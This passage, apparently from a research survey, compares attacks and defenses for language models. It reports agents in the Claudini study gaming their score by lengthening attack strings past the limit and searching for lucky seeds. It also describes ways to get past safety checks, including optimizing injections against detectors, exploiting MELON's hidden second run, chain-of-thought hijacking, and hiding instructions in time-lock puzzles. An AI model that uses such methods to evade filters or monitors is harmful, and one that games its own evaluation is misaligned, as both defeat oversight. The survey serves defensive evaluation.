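How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A model may work through an injected instruction in its reasoning, reject it, and give the user a clean answer. Wu and colleagues count the reasoning as a failure but agree that it usually matters less in practice. But if a secret appears in visible reasoning, the attacker has it, whatever the final answer says. A user can likewise copy harmful instructions from the reasoning and ignore the refusal that follows.

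So the two studies agree where they measure the same thing. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to correct its answer, but it also produces more text that could contain something harmful. The corrections matter if the user receives only the answer, but if the user can read everything, even one harmful passage may do harm that a later correction can't undo.

The same applies to a critique-and-revise loop. If the interface displays each draft while the model writes the next, the user has already seen whatever the critic flags, and more rounds can only add to what has leaked. Scoring only the last revision would miss this, so the tester has to score everything the user can see.

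Hiding the reasoning removes only part of the problem, because some models call outside tools while they reason, and a harmful call takes effect even if nobody reads the text around it. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could make such calls. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls every time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 87% of the time with 8,000. These open models only imitated tool use in response to a prompt, so the result may not carry over to models trained to use tools.

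Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants extracted it from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Success was rare, but common enough to make it doubtful that hidden reasoning can keep a secret. Their study left out parallel computation, such as voting among several separate lines of reasoning, which is closer to a loop with several critics.

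### Results on newer models

More recent experiments make it harder to treat reasoning as uniformly good or bad for safety. A very small amount can help a great deal. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that make quick decisions without reasoning, using records that an attacker had poisoned with misleading information. GPT-6 Luna in its fast mode still failed on 41.67% of the poisoned cases when told to ignore the added information. With about 30 tokens of reasoning and no warning, it failed on 16.67%, and adding an instruction to be cautious reduced that to 4.17%. It also answered all 48 clean cases correctly. Response time rose from a fraction of a second to nearly two seconds.

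Reasoning can also make models safer when they have to infer the harm in a request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful request through long documents, so that a model had to combine them to see what the user wanted. Higher reasoning effort made OpenAI's open GPT-oss models safer, especially in longer documents, but the gains shrank as effort rose and some unsafe answers remained. Wu and colleagues tested requests that stated the harm openly, which may be why longer reasoning helped so little in their tests.

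The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) measured the share of reasoning that dealt with safety on one set of attacks and found 27.9% when the model refused and 15.7% when the attack succeeded. The share also fell as attacks became more complex. This is a correlation, and a model that has already recognized an attack will naturally write more about safety, but it is consistent with the failures caused by distraction.

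Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, found that very long harmless reasoning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. Their attack succeeded at rates of 94% or more on four commercial models. Fortune (2025) reported that in research on an attack of this kind, the success rate was 27% with minimal reasoning, 51% at the usual length and at least 80% with extended reasoning. The models gave harmful final answers, so the visibility of their reasoning can't explain the result. It is closer to the nerd sniping that Zaremba and colleagues had suspected, in which the attacker controls what the extra computation is used for.

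*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) also found that the more deeply models reasoned, the more their performance suffered when their inputs were altered. Attackers can also lengthen the reasoning to waste compute. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes one attack that made reasoning models write six to seven times as much as they do for ordinary queries, and another that caused up to 46 times the usual overhead, even though the answers stayed correct.

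One proposed explanation for the mixed results is that reasoning helps most when a model is already robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that read images and text, with different amounts of adversarial training, and found that extra computation helped more as the starting model became more robust. It suggests this is because a model can follow a safety instruction on attacked data only if the data resembles something from its training. If the same holds for critique-and-revise loops, they would help least with the weak models that need them most. Gallego's two studies gave conflicting evidence on this.

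Reasoning alone does not make even strong models reliable. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) pressured nine frontier reasoning models over several turns and found "meaningful but incomplete robustness". Most did better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Self-doubt and giving in to social pressure accounted for half the failures. Both are a concern for a defense loop whose critic always begins by asserting that something is wrong.

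Anthropic's system cards allow a more direct comparison, because they report attacks on the same models with reasoning on and off. For coding and computer use, the security company Gray Swan ran Shade, an attack program that improves through search and training. In the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on newer ones, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The browsing tests used attacks by professional testers. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards.

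| Model and task | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.0% | 17.4% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| Opus 4.8, web browsing | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger version of Shade | 19.5% | 40.3% |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger version of Shade | 90.9% | 84.9% |

For Opus 4.8, reasoning cut attack success by more than half in coding but nearly doubled it in web browsing. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. A developer who had tested reasoning only on coding tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about browsing. The figures for Opus 5 are harder to interpret because a filter passed some of its requests to the older Opus 4.8.

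An earlier card reported almost no effect of reasoning on the coding results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Gray Swan later discovered that the runs labelled "no reasoning" had used reasoning because a default setting had changed. Software defaults had misled testers of image defenses in much the same way.

The strength of the attacker made far more difference than reasoning did. On the same 40 scenarios, the older version of Shade succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning, and the stronger version succeeded in 90.9%. Reasoning also helped less when Shade could retry. It halved the success rate per attempt on Sonnet 5, but with 200 attempts at each scenario, Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40, compared with all 40 when reasoning was off.

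## Open-ended attacks by search, people and AI agents

An open-ended attack keeps changing until it succeeds or its budget runs out. The main evidence on how well published language-model defenses withstand such attacks comes from Nasr and colleagues, who released their study in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference the next year. They attacked twelve defenses, none of which was a critique-and-revise loop, although one, MELON, also runs the model more than once.

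### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The defenses belong to four families:

- Prompting defenses add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which parts to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material, and RPO adds a safety prompt tuned against known attacks.
- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. They change its weights, so they are not inference-time defenses.
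- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate detectors that block suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defenses (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check and assume that the attacker doesn't know about it.

All four kinds of attacker propose some inputs, score the results, keep the best and use them to write the next batch. The gradient attacker needs the model's weights, and Nasr and colleagues used it only against RPO because such methods are still unreliable on text. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that they trained on the scores of its own attempts, after giving it the methods section of the defense's paper. The search attacker uses one model to rewrite promising earlier attempts and another to rate the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 people who took part in an online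 competition.

The study considers attackers with access to the model's weights, to its output and token probabilities, or to its output text alone. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work and mostly kept the benchmark the defense's designers had used. The results therefore don't rank all twelve defenses against each other.

Eight of the twelve defenses were tested on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, in which an agent does office and travel tasks while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. The table covers the seven defenses that can be added to any model. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark.

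| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini-2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
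| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The eighth defense, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model. Its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on this benchmark, but the search attacker reached 96%. On other benchmarks, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes by an automated judge are unlikely to explain these figures.

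PIGuard was the most resistant detector, at 71%, but the agent completed only about half as many user tasks with it. A filter that blocks that much ordinary work would stop some attacks even if it were bad at recognizing them.

The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defense, so a fixed-set test on that model could not have shown whether a defense helped. The search attacker succeeded 75% of the time without a defense and 47% with Spotlighting. That is a large drop, given that Spotlighting belongs to a family of defenses that adds no robustness, according to Nasr and colleagues. They expect a bigger budget to close the gap and note that results vary a lot between search runs, so a single run at 47% doesn't settle whether Spotlighting adds robustness.

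Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had reached a similar result seven months earlier with white-box access. They tested eight defenses on 100 cases, using agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent, and the best defense cut this to 12%. Attacks optimized against each defense succeeded more than 50% of the time in every test. To get past detectors, they minimized a weighted sum of two losses,

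$$
\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}},
$$

where the first term is low when the agent obeys the planted instruction and the second is low when the detector calls the text harmless. One trained detector had flagged 61% of the ordinary attacks. It flagged 1% of the optimized ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

One of the eight defenses paraphrases outside material before the agent reads it. Zhan and colleagues trained one string to steer the agent and a second to make the paraphraser leave the first intact, and this attack also succeeded more than 50% of the time. An attacker's text can survive a rewriting step if the attacker optimizes for that, at least when the rewriter is a small model whose weights the attacker has. A critique-and-revise loop is harder to attack this way because its rewriter also receives a critique that identifies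 what to remove.

### What knowledge of MELON was worth

MELON first runs the agent normally and records its tool calls. It then runs the agent again on the tools' output, but replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarize that output. If the agent makes one of the same calls in the second run, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON treats the output as containing an injection.

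An attack on MELON therefore has to meet two conditions:

$$
P(\text{success}) = P(\text{harmful call in run 1}) \cdot P(\text{no matching call in run 2} \mid \text{harmful call in run 1}).
$$

An attacker who doesn't know about the second run has no reason to work on the second factor. Nasr and colleagues measured how much this knowledge matters on Llama-3.3-70B. Without knowledge of MELON, the search attacker succeeded 76% of the time. Some planted instructions happened to work only in the real run, and the search kept them. With full knowledge of the MELON paper and its implementation, the attacker quickly found instructions whose effect depends on the task the model is doing, and success rose to 95%.

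This is the most direct measurement available of how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. The search attacker always succeeded against the same model with no defense, so MELON stopped 24% of attacks when the attacker didn't know the defense and 5% when it did, a reduction of about four-fifths.

Search raised the attack's success rate more than knowledge of the defense did. The fixed template succeeded 23% of the time against MELON on this model, and search accounted for 53 of the 72 percentage points between that result and the informed attack's. A tester who has no time to study a defense can still learn a lot by running a general search against it.

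The comparison covers one defense on one model. Knowing how the defense works may help an attacker more against MELON than against most defenses, because MELON's second prompt is supposed to be secret. It may help even more against a defense that a blind search can't get past by luck. An attacker who knew about a critique-and-revise loop could aim for text that affects the draft but not the critique, though nobody appears to have measured how much that knowledge would help.

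### People against the search attacker

The competition offered $20,000 in prizes and set 40 challenges across five defenses and ten models. Nasr and colleagues didn't tell participants that a defense might be present, so the test was black-box in terms of what they knew. But participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which is more than most people who plant text on a web page would see.

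On 29 scenarios that people and the search attacker both tried, the search succeeded in 69%. At least one person succeeded in every one.

The comparison favors the people because it sets one search run against as many as several hundred participants. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search therefore performed about as well as a capable individual. Nasr and colleagues think that several independent runs would improve its results, which seems likely given how much the runs vary. Until someone tries that, surviving one automated search is weaker evidence for a defense than surviving attacks by many people.

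The success rate per submission is harder to interpret. With PromptGuard protecting Gemini-2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% on the same task without it. PromptGuard probably didn't make the model easier to attack. The prizes rewarded short prompts, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting trimmed versions, and effort varied between people and challenges. MELON cut the rate on one version of Gemini-2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, but participants still produced 69 successful injections against it.

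### What an attacker gains from another attempt

Attack success can rise over repeated attempts because the attacker learns from failures or because it gets more chances to be lucky. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at ICML, uses a benchmark that separates these two effects. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) attacked each other and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as getting an assistant to reveal a password or approve a flawed paper. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw every reply, while the defender started afresh each round.

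In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (The conference listing by Jain and colleagues gives earlier figures of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

Luck could explain much of that rise. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, a test of 315 first rounds, the number each defender faced, could easily record no successes, yet at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 7% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control in three scenarios, preventing some attackers from seeing their earlier attempts or the replies. Those attackers succeeded in none of 36 trials, compared with 13 of 36 for attackers who could see both. In those scenarios, at least, learning accounted for nearly all the success.

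Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, got a seemingly opposite result. Their defense marks off the user's message and adds a safety reminder, then has the same model review its answer in a fresh context. This resembles a critique-and-revise loop, but if the review finds harm, the user gets a refusal instead of a rewritten answer. Bayoumi and colleagues first ran a fixed set of 300 harmful requests once each, then let an attacking model make up to ten attempts at each request.

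| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed set | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed set | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defense | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the safety reminder and Spotlighting performed almost equally well against the fixed set, but attackers given ten attempts beat Spotlighting about twice as often as they beat the reminder. Someone choosing between the two using only the fixed-set results could have picked the weaker one.

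Bayoumi and colleagues then hid the replies from the attacker on 100 of the requests and told it only that each attempt had failed. Against the layered defense on Qwen, the attacker succeeded on 41 requests without the replies and 48 with them. With no defense, it succeeded on 70 and 72, respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The two experiments may be compatible. The blind attacker in the Qwen test apparently still had its own earlier prompts, while the one in the ICML benchmark had no record of its earlier attempts and may have kept sending much the same attack. If so, most of the benefit came from not repeating failed ideas, and the wording of the refusals added little. The targets also differ a great deal, since jailbreaking small open models is much easier than tricking the benchmark's commercial models into a specific mistake. Hiding a defense loop's critique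 from the user, or making its refusals less informative, may therefore not slow an attacker much.

Giving the defender memory of earlier rounds helped more. In another control by Jain and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 trials without that memory and in 17 of 54 with it. A critic that sees the whole conversation might benefit similarly, but an attacker can remove that benefit by opening a new session.

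When replayed, successful attack sequences from the ICML benchmark worked again 67% of the time on the model they had originally beaten, but only 12% of the time on the other two. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model and tried each one once against Llama behind the same defense, where 7% worked. Fixed test sets consist largely of attacks found on other models, so testers should expect low success rates on them even if the defense does very little.

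The success rate also depends on the attacking model. Across the benchmark's three defenders, Opus succeeded as the attacker in 53 of 315 trials and GPT-5.4 in 17. Jain and colleagues note that attacking models can refuse to write some attacks, so a low success rate may partly reflect the attacker's own safety training.

### Can AI agents design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each one needs careful tuning to the defense. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether AI agents can break image defenses unaided. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the defenses written as exercises and 30% of those taken from real research code. Opus 4 is several generations old, so current agents would probably do better.

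*Claudini* (2026) had agents write algorithms that produce attacks, rather than the attacks themselves. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 33 published methods for finding a short string of tokens that forces a model to produce a chosen output, along with the methods' results and a program for testing new ones within a fixed amount of compute. The agent read the results, wrote a new method and tested it, repeating this cycle for about 100 rounds.

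One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, much as a critic does. On 40 harmful requests that the agent hadn't seen, the best published method got past the classifier 47.5% of the time. The best methods from two separate agent runs reached 75% and 80%. An agent also developed methods by forcing unrelated models to output random tokens. The best of these methods succeeded in all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, one of the models that Nasr and colleagues had attacked, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning.

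*Claudini* attributes most of this progress to recombining and tuning known methods, with few new ideas. An agent that started with one basic method and internet access did much worse than one with the full library of methods. Agents also cheated. After running out of real improvements, one lengthened the attack string beyond the limit and searched for lucky random seeds, which improved its score but did not make the attack work better on unseen cases.

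These results disprove part of the 2020 claim, because software can now do much of the tuning. In the informed attack on MELON, a language model went beyond tuning and worked out how to exploit the defense from a description of it. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report an automated black-box attack that considerably outperforms earlier ones against layered defenses, such as a model trained with Circuit Breakers plus a separate detector, without being adapted to each defense. But they compared it with other automated attacks, so the result doesn't show how a skilled person would have done on the same defenses.

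People still made some of the decisions Tramèr and colleagues considered most important. In *Claudini*, the researchers chose the output the attack had to force, and the agents only looked for better ways to force it. Choosing that output is fairly easy for a classifier, but someone testing a critique-and-revise loop would also have to decide how to score near misses. Nasr and colleagues likewise wrote a separate scoring function for several defenses. In one case, their attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defense.

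*Claudini* argues that surviving attacks of this kind should be the "minimum bar" for a new defense. That is reasonable for defenses whose weights are available, because the methods need gradients. But a defense that survives automated attacks may still fail against people. The automated search attacker failed in 31% of the shared scenarios, while people broke every shared scenario.

### Defenders who attack their own work

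Some designers now test their defenses against informed attackers before publishing. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, propose a filter for systems that retrieve documents to answer a question. It keeps the passages that are most relevant to the question and drops the rest, which should remove planted instructions about something else. It looks for the set of passages $C$ that maximizes

$$
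-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\big(1-\text{sim}(q,C)^2\big) - \alpha\,\text{Var}(C),
$$

where $\text{sim}(q,C)$ measures how close the passages are in meaning to the question $q$, $\text{Var}(C)$ measures how much they differ from one another, and $\alpha$ is a weight. An order to advertise shoes, hidden in an article about architecture, scores badly on both terms.

An attacker can also learn from the formula to make the planted text sound like the rest of the document. Phan and colleagues built such an attack with full knowledge of the algorithm and its settings, placing one disguised instruction near each end of the document. On Llama-3.1-70B, fixed attacks had succeeded about 0.5% of the time, while the informed attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on short documents and 23.20% on long ones, where the filter keeps 40 passages instead of five and so has more room for a planted one.

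MINE's designers call it the only usable defense under this attack, which is fair within their comparison. Two rival defenses had lower attack success rates on long documents, but with them the model answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, against 65% with MINE. However, the 4.76% and 23.20% figures come from one attack that the designers planned by hand. They didn't run a search that learns from failed attempts, and the gap between the two kinds of attack can be large, as it was for MELON.

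The test of the layered defense by Bayoumi and colleagues has the opposite limitation, because their attacker could try again but didn't know what the defense was. The test also used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. They describe their 45.0% and 11.7% as lower bounds for an attacker with more attempts. An attacker who knew the model would review its own answer could also ask for the answer in a form the review wouldn't recognize, a weakness that Bayoumi and colleagues point out.

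Designers who report breaking their own defense are easy to believe because they had reason to hope it would hold, but if they fail to break it, readers can't easily judge how hard they tried or how good they are at attacking. Data Sentinel, for example, hides a secret key in a test prompt and treats the input as safe if a detector model can still repeat the key. Its designers trained the detector against adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none. The reinforcement-learning attacker of Nasr and colleagues evaded it in every case and made the model do the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as on an undefended model.

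That attacker's early attempts all scored low. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked, and it then improved them quickly. A designer who had stopped at a modest budget would have seen only failures and could honestly have reported that an adaptive attack didn't work.

Designers usually know best where their defense is weak. Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time trying to break it by hand and to release it in a form that other people can easily try. They also ask companies to tell human testers about any defenses in place, which they didn't do in their own competition. Bayoumi and colleagues offer researchers the 664 attacks that beat their defended models. Like any fixed set, these attacks won't be adapted to a new defense, but its designer can use them as starting points for a search.

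### Does an unlimited budget prove anything?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and say they are asking whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. One could object that we learn little about practical security this way. Real attackers have limited money and patience, so a defense that makes an attack a hundred times more expensive may stop most of them, as an ordinary lock does, even if it would eventually fail.

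Nasr and colleagues reply that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes a lot of computation, but only if it takes more than anyone can perform, as in cryptography. They don't count a defense as secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day.

That reply sets a very high standard, and a designer could reasonably claim less. But the measurements are a better answer to the objection than the principle is, because the attacks in these tests needed few queries and little time. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the search attacker needed a median of 13 queries for its first success with no defense and 46 with PIGuard, counting only the cases in which it succeeded. The highest median for any combination of model and defense was 110. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics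 card. PIGuard more than tripled the number of queries the attacker needed, but an automated attacker can easily send that many, and the defense cut the number of tasks the agent completed by nearly half.

The objection is stronger when it concerns feedback. Against the filters, the search attacker received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. An outsider who plants text in someone else's inbox would normally get neither. That outsider could practice on a private copy if the defense is public, as most of the twelve are. Model Armor is proprietary, but anyone who can buy access could practice on it too. If only the operator can run a defense, an outsider may struggle to get hundreds of attempts with feedback, and a success rate measured that way could overstate the risk from that attacker.

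## Proofs and certificates

Running attacks gives only a lower bound on the risk, but a proof can give an upper bound. If a proof shows that every attack in a threat model fails on some share of cases, even the best attack in that model can succeed only on the rest, and evaluators don't have to find it. However, the proof needs a mathematically precise threat model, and the threat models available for language models cover a much narrower range of attacks than people actually use.

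### Randomized smoothing for images

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any image classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. To classify an image, $g$ adds random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common label. A small, carefully chosen change may fool $f$ on a single image, but it barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change many of their labels.

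Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose $f$ gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change to the image smaller than

$$
R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)
$$

can alter the label that $g$ returns. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28.

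For example, suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.5$, and $f$ labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "cat". Every other label gets at most 10%, so $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$. The guarantee must hold even for the worst classifier consistent with that 90%, which has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. Moving the image by 0.5, or one standard deviation, reduces this classifier's "cat" share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. At 0.64 the share falls to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

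The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it applies to networks too large to analyse. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius. In practice a defender has to estimate the shares from a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance, set in advance, of being wrong.

The radii were modest in 2019. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49%, and the best for a radius of 3 had 12%. A radius of 1 allows a change of 8 brightness levels to each of 1,000 pixels. The usual CIFAR-10 limit allows a change of 8 levels to every pixel value, which permits a total distance of about 1.7 on much smaller images. More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognize. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 and 44% for the one used at radius 3.

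### Erase-and-check

Someone attacking a language model has no reason to keep the changes small, so *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) assumes a limit on how much text the attacker adds. Its procedure, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version, it rejects the prompt.

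Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request $P$ and appends a string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$. If the filter recognizes $P$ as harmful, erase-and-check must reject the attacked prompt, whatever $\alpha$ contains. Averaged over a collection of harmful requests, and counting a detection as 1 and a miss as 0, this gives

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{filter}(P)\big] \quad \text{for every } |\alpha| \le d .
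$$

The certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on undisguised harmful requests. Llama 2, prompted to act as the filter, recognized 92% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, so its certified detection rate is also 92%. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained as a filter, recognized all 120 harmful requests in its test set. Without the erasing step, an optimized 12-token suffix reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

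Kumar and colleagues extend the guarantee to a block of tokens inserted anywhere in the request, and to separate tokens scattered through it. The number of checks rises steeply because the procedure has to try removing every block or combination of tokens up to the limit. For a 20-token prompt and a limit of six added tokens, it checks 6 shortened versions for a suffix, 105 for a single block and 60,459 for scattered tokens. Even with the fast DistilBERT filter, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. A faster variant checks a random 30% of the versions produced by removing suffixes. It caught more than 90% of the attacks in their tests, but it has no certificate because it may skip the version with the whole attack removed.

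A filter that called every prompt harmful would have a perfect certificate, so accuracy on safe prompts also matters. This accuracy is measured, not proved. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end of the prompt, it was 97% for Llama 2 and 98% for DistilBERT. Erasing more tokens gives the filter more chances to flag a safe prompt by mistake.

The larger gap is that the theorem covers only attacks that keep the harmful request word for word inside the prompt. It does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, translates it, splits it over several messages, or wraps it in a role-play story longer than $d$ tokens. Many of the jailbreaks in the earlier tests do one of these things.

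Other text certificates are closer to smoothing. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly remove tokens from the part of the prompt that an attacker can alter, and certify the result against a limited number of changed tokens. On Llama-3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, though this is a measured result, not the certified bound.

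SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in copies of the prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually instead of dropping to zero. It assumes instead that the attack fails with high probability. I think both certificates are much weaker than erase-and-check's guarantee, because they depend on assumptions about how attacks behave. An attacker who knows the defense can search for a prompt that still works after the changes.

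### Limits on what a system may do

For a model that can send email or delete files, a different kind of proof can show which actions the surrounding software will permit. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) proves a limit on actions but evaluates the defense of the text only by measurement.

The system gives each input a trust level according to the channel it came through. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Text on a web page keeps the trust level of a web page even if it is presented as coming from the operator. Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest level among them. Ordinary code outside the model applies these rules and permits an action only if the inputs controlling it are trusted enough.

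Shkolnikov checked these rules on 8,729 configurations of inputs and found none in which an untrusted input could authorize an action or change the task. Because combining inputs never raises their trust level, the result extends to chains of any length. It holds even if the supplier trained the model to misbehave, since the model never decides what is authorized. It assumes that the operator is honest, every input is labeled correctly, and nobody has tampered with the code that checks and carries out actions.

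For the text, the model first strips commands from less trusted material and then answers with every source labelled. On an unmodified Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%. Attackers who adapted to the defense reduced that share to 87%, but they had only ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios, and Shkolnikov designed both the defense and the tests. In one failure, the system followed a planted instruction to write a haiku about two characters instead of summarizing their relationship. The guarantee still held because no unauthorized action followed.

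CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also protects actions by design. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted material but can't call tools or send instructions to the first. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and permitted readers.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address given in some meeting notes. An attacker who has edited the notes can't add a step to the plan, but can replace the address. Separating the models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also checks the tags against a security policy before each tool call. The interpreter blocks the email to an outsider if the policy allows only colleagues to read the report, but a policy that is too loose lets the email through.

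*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. CaMeL's guarantee depends on its interpreter, which, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), inherits Python features that make information flow hard to verify. Shkolnikov notes that CaMeL's proof covers the agent's tool calls but not every channel the model reads.

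Both designs suit prompt injection, where the attacker usually wants the system to take some action. They help much less against jailbreaks, because the attacker wants the harmful text itself.

### When filtering provably fails

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

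Their main tool is a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known kind asks for

$$
r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,
$$

where $p$ and $q$ are secret prime numbers and "mod" means the remainder after division. Solving it appears to require $t$ squarings, one after another. Whoever made the puzzle knows $p$ and $q$, and can first reduce the exponent to its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, the exponent 1,024 shrinks to 4, and the answer is $2^4=16$. Someone who knows only that $n=77$ reaches the same answer after ten squarings. Real puzzles use primes far too large to find by trial.

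A language model writes text by making random choices. Ball and colleagues replace those choices with a puzzle and an encrypted harmful instruction, processed to look random, so that the resulting prompt looks innocent. They then build a model that recovers the choices, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect the hidden instruction.

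The 2025 paper and its published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), contain five results of this kind, each with its own conditions. In the table, "polynomial time" is the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| Task of the filter | Filters covered | What the model must be like | Assumption |
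|---|---|---|---|
| Detect harmful prompts | Much faster than the model | Solves puzzles hidden in prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Detect harmful prompts | Any polynomial-time filter | Shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist |
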